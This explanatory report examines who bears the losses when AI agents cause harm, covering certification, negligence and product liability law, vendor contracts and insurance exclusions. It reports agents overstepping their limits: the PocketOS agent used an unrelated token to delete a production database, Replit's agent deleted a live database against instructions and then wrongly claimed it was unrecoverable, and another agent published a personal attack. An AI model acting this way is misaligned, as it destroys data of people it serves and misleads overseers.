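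AIUC's defenders reply that repeated technical tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, since an agent that pays a forbidden refund during a test has failed, regardless of the vendor's policies. AIUC's founders also argue that they have a reason to be strict, because their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

The argument from testing seems stronger, provided that the testers choose difficult cases and buyers can see the results. The insurance incentive is real but narrower, since it applies only to covered losses from certified agents that AIUC also insures. A vendor that bought only the certificate would pay AIUC a fee without exposing it to those losses. A scandal could still hurt AIUC's reputation, but rating agencies faced the same risk, so it may not be a sufficient check.

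A large buyer can reduce its dependence on AIUC by using its audit rights to run its own tests. AIUC says relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If many buyers accepted the same test and it missed a common way of tricking refund agents, they would all be exposed.

#### Small buyers

A ten-person shop usually has to accept a vendor's standard contract, with no right to audit and no say in the product's design. Certificates may help such buyers most. If a vendor adds transaction limits and quarterly tests to win a bank's business, the shop can benefit without negotiating. This works less well for approval prompts, because AIUC-1 doesn't require them and the shop may never turn them on.

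Vendors may have little bargaining power with model developers. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of deployments depend on three developers. The refund vendor can promise its customers notice of a new model only if the developer tells it in time. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognize effective private standards in their purchasing requirements. This could give vendors a reason to meet those standards even if few other customers ask, but it would also strengthen whichever company controls the standard.

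#### Buyers who want speed

The department paying for a customer-service agent may care most about how many conversations the agent finishes without involving staff. Some vendors charge for each conversation their agent resolves, so they can lose revenue when it hands a customer to a person. The vendor and the department then both have a reason to limit how often the agent involves a person, and the security team may be the only party asking for more human involvement.

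Suppose the retailer has 10,000 customer conversations a month, and each one that reaches an employee costs $5. One vendor's agent resolves 70% of them. A rival's more cautious agent resolves 60%, which adds $5,000 a month in staff costs. If the hourly limit keeps the loss from a serious incident to about $10,000, the cautious agent would have to prevent one such incident every two months to be worth the extra cost. Unless the retailer expected incidents that often, it would do better to buy the first agent and keep the limit.

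## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

If the refund agent pays fraudsters $10,000, the retailer loses the money. The retailer also sets the agent's limits, so it can make another such loss less likely. Other losses are harder to assign. The people who lose the most may have no access to the agent's settings, and the companies that could have made the agent safer often have contracts that limit what they owe.

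The deployer immediately bears any damage to its own data, systems or business, called a first-party loss, without anyone having to prove anything. If the agent harms an outsider, the outsider bears the loss unless they make a successful claim. The deployer's duty to compensate them is called third-party liability.

### The PocketOS and Replit deletions

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live copy its customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

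The agent was working in a test environment when a login credential didn't match. It looked for another, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, also erased the backups in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

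Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The lasting harm was therefore disruption and a lot of lost staff time, but for more than a day three months of records seemed to be lost.

| Party | What it could have changed | What it lost |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Cursor's permission mode, where it kept the token, separate backups | Access to its data, staff time, customers' trust |
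| Cursor | The agent's safeguards and prompts | Reputation |
| Railway | The token's powers, a delay before deletion | Recovery work, reputation |
| Anthropic | The model's behavior | Reputation |
| Rental businesses | Almost nothing | Bookings and a day or more of normal work |

The claim about institutions requires a large loss and access to the settings, and PocketOS had both. Crane doesn't say which permission mode Cursor was in. If Cursor had asked before running the command, a developer would have seen a request containing the word "volumeDelete" and a string of letters and numbers, but nothing showing that the volume held live data. A careful developer might still have refused, because the task didn't involve deleting anything.

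The rental businesses had no such control. They could have kept their own copies of their bookings, but they couldn't choose PocketOS's permission mode and probably didn't know that an agent could reach their data.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. A court dividing the blame would have to settle such details. Each company could point to a safeguard that another had left out.

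Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard, rather than adding approval prompts for agents. This protects its customers whatever permission mode their agents use. Publicity seems to have played a large part in Railway's response. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted through the API on April 13, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery, another customer asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. An employee answered that the cases were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway's API.

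Replit's case in July 2025 was simpler because one vendor controlled more of the system. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it not to make any changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, promised Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would keep development and production databases separate.

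In both cases the user's side suffered the first-party loss, and a vendor then made the agent's mistakes less destructive for everyone without a court ordering it. Vendors respond to losses they don't legally have to pay for if the losses are embarrassing enough, which is less help to people whose accidents attract no attention.

Individuals who choose their own agent's settings bear all of their own (first-party) losses. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude also deleted a year of the professor's lecture notes. Apart from Anthropic, which had its reputation to protect, nobody else had much reason to prevent that loss.

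### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known third-party case involves a much smaller sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

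In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

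Air Canada controlled the chatbot and bore the loss, but that may not have given it a reason to have people approve the chatbot's answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 led to a C$650 claim. Reviewing all 10,000 at 50 cents each would cost C$5,000. The airline would do better to correct the chatbot, make it quote the policy page, or pay such claims.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. It was based on negligent misrepresentation, a legal claim that covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relies on. An agent that deletes a client's files or signs a contract may lead to quite different claims.

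### Four legal routes

The law gives an injured person several ways to make a company pay, and they treat approval prompts differently.

| Legal route | Do fewer approvals count against the deployer? | Does a recorded approval protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's responsibility for its staff | Yes, if the choice made the employee careless | Not if the approver was careless |
| Negligence | Yes, if a reasonable company would have asked | Partly, if the approver could judge the action |
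| Product liability | Usually only as shared fault | It may help the vendor more |
| The agent's act as the company's own | No, because the company is responsible anyway | No |

#### The employer's responsibility

An employer generally has to pay for harm its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a developer carelessly runs an agent in bypass mode and it wipes a client's server, the client can claim from the developer's employer. The employer would still be liable if the command had a recorded approval, because the person who approved it is usually an employee too. The record might help the client by proving that someone saw the command and let it run.

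The employee could also be liable, but clients normally pursue the employer because it has more money. The employer rarely recovers anything from the employee, and in California, labor law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Employees who use agents therefore bear little of the loss, so the employer has to use settings and discipline to make them careful.

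Courts might borrow ideas from employment cases, even though an agent isn't legally an employee. Yao proposes one way to do this in *Acting with AI*. If a person sets a goal and leaves the agent to choose how to reach it, the agent resembles an independent contractor, and clients generally aren't liable for a contractor's methods. If the agent abandons the goal altogether, it resembles an employee who leaves work to run a personal errand, for which the employer isn't liable either. In both cases, Yao would place more of the loss on the developer or the company that gave the agent its powers.

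Treating an agent like a contractor could discourage approval prompts, because a user who reviewed each step would have controlled the agent's methods and could be more exposed to liability than one who let it run unchecked. Yao partly answers this by treating an informed choice of autonomous mode as a decision in its own right, which could increase the user's share of the fault. The proposal also expects the agent to seek confirmation before actions that are irreversible, financially significant or likely to affect outsiders. But it is only a proposal, and a deployer's lawyers couldn't safely assume that courts would accept the comparison with contractors. Clients of human contractors also lose their protection from liability in some situations, such as when they carelessly choose an unsuitable contractor.

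#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused the harm. US courts sometimes decide whether a company fell short by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand set out this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The test closely resembles the decision rule in the first section, except that it counts the whole loss, whoever bears it.

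Based on the earlier figures, a company could reasonably leave out prompts before routine actions, but not before the few that are likely to cause serious damage. Auto mode prevented far more loss in the same example, so choosing bypass mode when an automated check was available would be harder to defend than choosing that check over manual approval.

Causation makes this difference larger. The injured person normally has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A check that catches 89% of dangerous commands probably would have, but a prompt asking a person for approval probably would not if people catch only 13.6%. That average isn't decisive, since a developer who knew the project might well have refused the command in question. But a company could use Anthropic's experiment to defend itself against a claim that it should have asked a person,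 and a claimant could use it to argue that the company should have used auto mode.

A recorded approval helps the company show that it had a safeguard, but much less so if the log shows that the approver took two seconds or saw only a raw command. In Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, a jury trial consultant warns that jurors may think the company should have foreseen an agent's unexpected behavior, and advises companies to document their controls.

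Many US courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, unless the parties had a special relationship. A rental business that lost a Saturday's income because of PocketOS's agent might therefore have to rely on its contract with PocketOS, even if the choice of settings was careless.

#### Product liability

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries or property damage caused by defective products. For some kinds of defect, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, although US cases about design often depend on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. A vendor whose agent deletes databases without confirmation might face such a claim, but US courts disagree on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character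 Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

This route mainly affects vendors, who choose the default mode and decide which safeguards users can turn off. A vendor could more easily argue that the deployer shared the blame if the deployer chose bypass mode, or if a record shows that a person approved the action when prompted. So vendors have a legal reason to keep offering approval prompts even if they believe an automated check works better. Purely financial losses are generally excluded here too, and courts may not regard a deleted database as damaged property.

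#### The company's own act

Some legal rules treat an agent's actions as the company's own. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A company that lets an agent place orders could therefore have to pay for a bad order, and having turned off approvals wouldn't be an excuse.

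Outsiders may still have to show that the agent had authority to make the deal. Yao describes a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened a ban. Heyneman eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to resolve the dispute and attend. Yao argues that a general request for meetings shouldn't authorize a five-figure commitment.

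The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes a similar view of responsibility. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, compared agents to tools at an event in September 2026 and rejected language that makes them sound like independent people. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, expects that companies will need logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. These logs would record a decision to allow bypass mode as well as any approvals.

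This reasoning doesn't extend to every law. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access. If an agent breaks into another company's system while trying to finish a harmless task, its deployer may not have intended that access. Zweifel-Keegan reports testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents.

### California and European law

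California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing, as a defense, that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law applies to deployers as well as vendors.

AB 316 doesn't make defendants automatically liable. The injured person still needs a valid claim, such as negligence, and defendants can raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If a customer sued PocketOS, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that it had no way to know what the token could do. The dispute would then be about what each company did to control the agent, which makes permission settings more important as evidence.

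The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person.

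Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), certain property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Someone whose agent deleted family photographs could have a claim, but a lecturer who lost teaching notes couldn't claim for them, and neither could a company in PocketOS's position.

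The directive also does little to make deployers cautious. A deployer can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, but selecting a permission mode that the vendor offers probably wouldn't count. Vendors have more reason to be cautious, because a court judging whether a product is defective considers how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and a vendor that offers bypass mode should expect customers to turn it on. A clear warning about bypass mode would still help the vendor, because a user who was also at fault may receive less compensation.

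A second proposed EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have put more pressure on deployers by making it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. In some cases involving high-risk systems, a court could have presumed a link between the harm and a deployer's failure to monitor the system or follow its instructions. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so claims that a deployer was careless still depend mostly on each member state's own law.

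### Proposals in the US Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The same article cites legal experts who doubt that existing law makes creators liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime for a human.

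Members of Congress have several competing proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Most concentrate on the developer:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them.
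- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems. Deployers could be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explains in its summary.

These proposals would help some victims get paid, but could make deployers less likely to lock settings. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and able to pay. A deployer that expected the developer to pay would have less reason to forbid bypass mode. The developer would have more reason to improve its automated check or stop offering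 bypass mode, but it can't know which databases matter most to each customer.

This trade-off may be acceptable, because a developer can protect millions of sessions with one change, while deployers would have to configure their agents one by one. But caution would then come mainly from vendors, and less from employers and corporate buyers.

Other drafts are broader. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would create liabilities for both developers and deployers and override state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes another Senate draft that would also override state rules and would impose a duty of care on AI firms. Depending on its final wording, either bill might displace AB 316 before courts had settled what AB 316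 means.

### Who bears a $500,000 loss under a vendor's contract

Contracts determine in advance who bears many of these losses. In their standard terms for business customers published in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI made no broad promises that their services would work correctly, and both generally excluded liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits. With some exceptions, both also capped their total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

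Both companies also gave indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims against the customer, mainly over intellectual property, such as a claim that the model's output infringed someone's copyright. The indemnities didn't cover a lawsuit from one of the customer's clients whose database the agent had deleted. In some circumstances the customer had to indemnify the vendor, for instance if the customer broke the vendor's usage rules.

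Suppose a software company pays a vendor $24,000 a year for a coding agent under terms like these. The agent deletes a database, which costs the company $200,000 in repairs and costs its 100 customers $3,000 each. Each customer pays the company $1,200 a year, and the company's own contracts limit its liability to one year's fees. If the company can recover the maximum from the vendor and its customers can recover the maximum from the company, the $500,000 divides as follows:

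| Who bears it | How | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Pays one year's fees | $24,000 |
| Software company | Bears its own loss and pays $120,000 to customers, minus the vendor's payment | $296,000 |
| The company's customers | Bear what the company's cap leaves uncovered | $180,000 |
| Employee who ran the agent | Pays nothing | $0 |

The software company bears 59% of the loss and controls its agents' settings. That supports the premise that institutions bear more than users do, and it gives the company a strong reason to prevent a repeat. But its customers bear 36% and have no influence over the settings, while the vendor bears less than 5%. The vendor might pay nothing, because the company would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract or was otherwise at fault, and that the loss wasn't of an excluded kind.

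If the agent instead harmed people who never signed the company's contract, the contract's cap wouldn't bind them. If they could prove $300,000 in damages, the company would have to pay all of it, and its total loss after the vendor's contribution would be $476,000.

Larger buyers can negotiate better terms. A bank might get a vendor to accept a liability cap of several times the annual fee, or to pay for data losses that result from a security failure. Courts may also refuse to apply a cap to very serious misconduct. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for the most powerful AI systems, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. The complaint is fair about the model itself, but a small firm can still choose the agent's permission mode and keep a backup the agent can't reach.

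Individuals had even less protection. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users capped its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever was greater. A freelancer paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 under that clause, even if a client was demanding $500,000.

### Whether liability makes companies careful

The argument for relying on liability is that it makes the party in control weigh harm to others as well as to itself. Without liability, a company deciding whether its agent should ask before emailing a customer's data would count only its own losses. If it had to compensate the customer in full, it would take the same precautions as if the data were its own. Lawmakers wouldn't need to know whether a prompt, a sandbox or a deny rule worked best, because the company would have a reason to find out.

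Liability can influence companies without many lawsuits, because they respond to their lawyers' advice and to other companies' cases, and may change a setting long before anyone sues them. But it only works if they expect to pay for most of the harm they cause, and there are several reasons they might not.

Some companies can't pay for the losses their agents cause. A company with $200,000 can't pay a $500,000 judgment, and its owners usually don't have to make up the difference. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper of that name. For such a company, an accident that costs outsiders $500,000 is no worse than one that costs them $200,000, so it may take reasonable care to prevent ordinary mistakes but very little to prevent catastrophic ones. Small firms may also have no separate security staff to object to the risk.

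Victims may be unable to work out what an agent did or who operates it. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reconstructing what the agent had done, and why, wasn't straightforward. Yao describes an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and hadn't read the post. Yue knew whose agent had deleted her inbox, but someone in the maintainer's position would have to identify the operator before suing, and the operator might live in another country.

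These problems can combine. Suppose an agent's mistake would cost outsiders $500,000, the company responsible has only $200,000, and the victims would trace the harm and win half the time. The company would then pay $100,000 on average, a fifth of the harm. If an action had a one-in-50,000 chance of causing this loss, a prompt beforehand with the 13.6% catch rate would prevent an average of $1.36 in harm but save the company only 27 cents. If the prompt cost 50 cents, the company would leave it out.

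Many losses are also too small to be worth claiming. Moffatt recovered C$812 because the tribunal was cheap to use and the chatbot's answer was on record. Air Canada may have paid nothing to other customers who got the same answer and gave up after the airline refused them. A consumer protection agency or a class action can combine small claims, but this is harder when an agent makes a different mistake for each customer.

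The case took about 15 months from the chatbot's answer to the ruling, which is quick compared with many lawsuits. A court that rules in 2028 on the settings a company chose in 2026 will be judging a product that has changed many times since. Companies can still learn general principles from such a ruling, such as that a business is responsible for its chatbot. The ruling will be less useful for deciding whether auto mode is a reasonable substitute for manual approval, because by then auto mode's check may be much better or the attacks on it more sophisticated.

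A company that expects to pay for a loss in full still has to influence the employee using the agent, who doesn't expect to pay. Disciplining employees after an accident may do little to change their habits if accidents are rare and skipping prompts saves time every day. Liability therefore works better if it leads an administrator to lock a setting. It works better still if it leads someone to make the action reversible, as Railway did, because the result then no longer depends on the employee's attention.

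### The approver who takes the blame

Liability may also encourage companies to have a person approve an agent's actions mainly so that the person can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a court treats a recorded approval as proof of care, a company can get that proof for a few cents per click, whether or not the approvals prevent any harm.

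A fatal accident in 2018 shows how blame and payment can go to different parties. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with members of her family within weeks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had done too little to supervise its drivers or keep them from becoming complacent.

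A company gains little in civil claims by blaming its own employee, because it usually has to pay for that employee's carelessness. The objection is stronger when the approver works for someone else. A vendor can ask its customer to approve each action and later argue that the customer accepted the risk. A consultancy can have its client approve an agent's changes to the client's systems. In both cases the prompt moves part of the loss to the approver, so the company that designed the prompt benefits even if the approver can't tell what the command will do.

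Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what the approver could have known. Yao's standard would require an agent to describe a high-risk action before asking for confirmation, so a prompt that showed only "python3 setup.py" would do little to protect the company. The standard would not treat one broad grant of autonomy as consent to everything that followed. It would also require tamper-evident records and let a court draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logs if they were missing or selective.

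A company that tests its approvers with planted commands takes a legal risk. If its staff catch only one in seven, a claimant's lawyer may be able to obtain that result and argue that the company knew its safeguard was weak. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer not to run the test.

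## Which insurance policies cover agent errors

A company that has to pay for its agent's mistake may be able to recover the money from an insurer. Ordinary business policies cover particular kinds of loss, such as an injury or a data breach, so whether they pay depends on the loss the mistake caused. Most of them don't mention AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording to exclude AI, and a few insurers now sell policies that expressly cover it.

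### The main business policies

Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. It suits an agent that controls warehouse machinery better than one that edits files, because the standard US form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. A company whose agent deleted a client's database would therefore usually get nothing from its CGL policy.

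Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, covers claims that a technology company's product or service failed because of a negligent mistake. Accountants, lawyers and other professionals buy similar cover for their work. A company that sells an AI agent for handling refunds would probably have tech E&O, but a retailer that uses the agent might not, because it sells goods rather than technology.

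Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and computer break-ins, often including the policyholder's own costs. The law firm Fenwick considers it currently the most stable source of cover for AI losses. According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, many cyber insurers treat AI as an extension of familiar risks, such as unauthorized access and fraud.

An agent can do a lot of damage without anyone breaking in. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a review of 357 public AI incidents by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers. She found that in 329 of them, no standard security control, such as a software patch or a second login step, would have applied. Her review was about prevention rather than insurance cover, but it suggests why a policy designed around intruders may fit agents poorly. An agent that pays a wrongful refund, for example,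 has a valid login and permission to make payments.

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims about how a company's leaders ran it. Investors might sue, for example, if the company exaggerated how well it controlled its agents. Companies may also have insurance for employment disputes, which could apply if an AI hiring tool discriminated against applicants, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026).

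### One incident under four policies

Suppose the retailer's refund agent misreads the returns policy one weekend and wrongly pays 1,500 refunds of $40, a total of $60,000. It also includes other customers' names, addresses and orders in the confirmation emails. The retailer spends $90,000 on lawyers, an investigation and letters to the people affected, then settles their privacy claims for $150,000.

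| Policy | What has to happen | Likely result for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | An outsider claims for injury, physical damage or a wrong such as invasion of privacy | The privacy claims might qualify, but many policies exclude disclosures of personal data |
| Tech E&O | Someone claims that a technology product or service failed | The vendor's policy might pay if the retailer can show that the vendor was at fault |
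| Cyber | Personal data gets out | Probably pays for the response and the settlement, minus a deductible |
| Directors and officers | Someone makes a claim against the company's leaders | Pays nothing unless, for instance, investors sue |

None of the four policies clearly covers the $60,000 in refunds, because no outsider is claiming that money from the retailer and nobody stole it. If fraudsters had tricked the agent, a cyber or crime policy might have paid, though some policies cover this kind of fraud only when it deceives a person.

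With a $25,000 deductible, the cyber policy would pay $215,000 of the $300,000 total, and the retailer would pay the remaining $85,000, or 28%. If the cyber policy excluded AI, the retailer could have to pay the full $300,000.

An insurer might also argue that the loss belongs under a different policy. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* acknowledges that one AI event can trigger several policies, but none of them is guaranteed to pay in full. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so exclusions can overlap and leave some losses uncovered. Coverage may also depend on how the customers' lawyers word the claim. For example, cyber insurance is more likely to apply to a complaint that the retailer exposed personal data than to one that its service was careless.

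Large companies sometimes fill such gaps in cover with a captive, an insurance company they own. A captive can spread the cost of a loss over several years or buy further cover from other insurers. The company still bears any loss those insurers don't cover, so it still has a reason to be careful.

### Silent cover

Insurance that neither names nor excludes AI losses is called silent cover. If an employee's AI agent exposes customer data and the cyber policy covers data exposure without specifying how the exposure must occur, the insurer may have to pay. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurance handled AI this way for most of the period in which it was spreading into business.

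As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in silent cover, according to Trout and colleagues. They took the figure from a fact sheet by Aon, an insurance broker that employs three of their co-authors. It can only be a rough estimate, because the same passage warns that many of the people who manage insurers' portfolios "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks". Even if the figure is right, insurers may not pay for 90% of agent losses, because silent cover leaves the insurer and the policyholder to argue after a loss about what the policy means.

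Silent cover is probably the arrangement least likely to make companies cautious. It reduces the deployer's share of a loss, but the insurer hasn't asked how the agent works, so it can't require anything in return. The retailer in the example could let its agent pay refunds of any size without approval, and the cyber insurer might learn of this only when the retailer made a claim.

Silent cover seems to have remained common into September, when *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard for covering companies that use AI.

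### The three standard exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the standard forms that most US general liability policies are based on. It published a set of generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and three of them for general liability took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to add them. Carrier Management gives Verisk's descriptions of what each one removes from coverage.

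| Form | What it removes if the loss arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and finished work |

The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can "create content or responses", such as text, images or code. Agents based on language models fit this definition because they produce text and code to carry out their tasks. Trout and colleagues object that it doesn't distinguish agents that take actions from simpler systems that return an answer and wait, although agents can do far more damage. An insurer that wanted to exclude only agents, or only agents that run without approval, would need different wording.

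The words "arising out of" also broaden the exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributed to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

Policyholders would have some good arguments against such a refusal. Jones Day, which advises them, notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and expect clear language. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* adds that insurers may also have to pay to defend policyholders against lawsuits that mix AI and non-AI allegations. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Claims Journal that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the new exclusions.

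These three forms may change very little for most office and coding agents. In the refund example, CG 40 47 would remove coverage for a privacy claim that many general liability policies already exclude, and it wouldn't affect the cyber policy. When PocketOS's agent deleted the company's production database, general liability insurance probably wouldn't have covered the loss even without these forms. The forms matter much more to builders, manufacturers and anyone else whose AI could contribute to a physical injury.

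### Broader exclusions by individual insurers

Some insurers have written their own exclusions for the policies that agent errors are more likely to affect. Berkley offers the best known, an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' liability, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies (which cover claims about managing employee benefits). The exclusion's definition of AI, quoted by Jones Day, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That includes agents as well as much older software, such as a bank's fraud detector.

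Lathrop GPM, McMullin's firm, says absolute exclusions can apply to statements by chatbots or virtual agents, and to claims that a company had inadequate AI policies, training or controls, or failed in a duty to oversee its AI. The excluded statements would include a promise like the one Air Canada's chatbot made about bereavement fares. A company sued for letting its agents run in bypass mode could therefore lose cover both for what the agents did and for the decision to leave them unsupervised.

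An insurer can also remove AI cover without adding a clause labelled an AI exclusion. Fenwick says insurers sometimes do this by narrowing a definition or revising the main policy form, and that the policyholder may not notice until it makes a claim. For instance, a tech E&O policy might start defining a covered service as work performed by employees, which could exclude an agent's mistake without mentioning AI.

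### Forms filed and forms in use

Most US states require insurers to file new policy forms with a regulator, so public records show how many AI exclusions they have prepared. Rosanes reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, and 3,955 concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

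A record in force means that an insurer may use a form in one state, but the headline of *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the 2,369 records as policies. An insurer can create 49 records by filing one form in 49 states without adding it to any policy, while a form with only one record could be on 10,000 policies.

Insurers have several reasons to file a form they aren't ready to use. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. Filing early also gets the state approval process started. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold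 back, because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell to companies that use AI everywhere.

The filings do show that many insurers want the option. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions. Regulators have rarely objected. Big “I” cites an April analysis that found regulators had approved over 41% of the filings and rejected less than 1%, while Trout and colleagues put approvals at over 80%. The two sources may have counted different forms or treated undecided filings differently.

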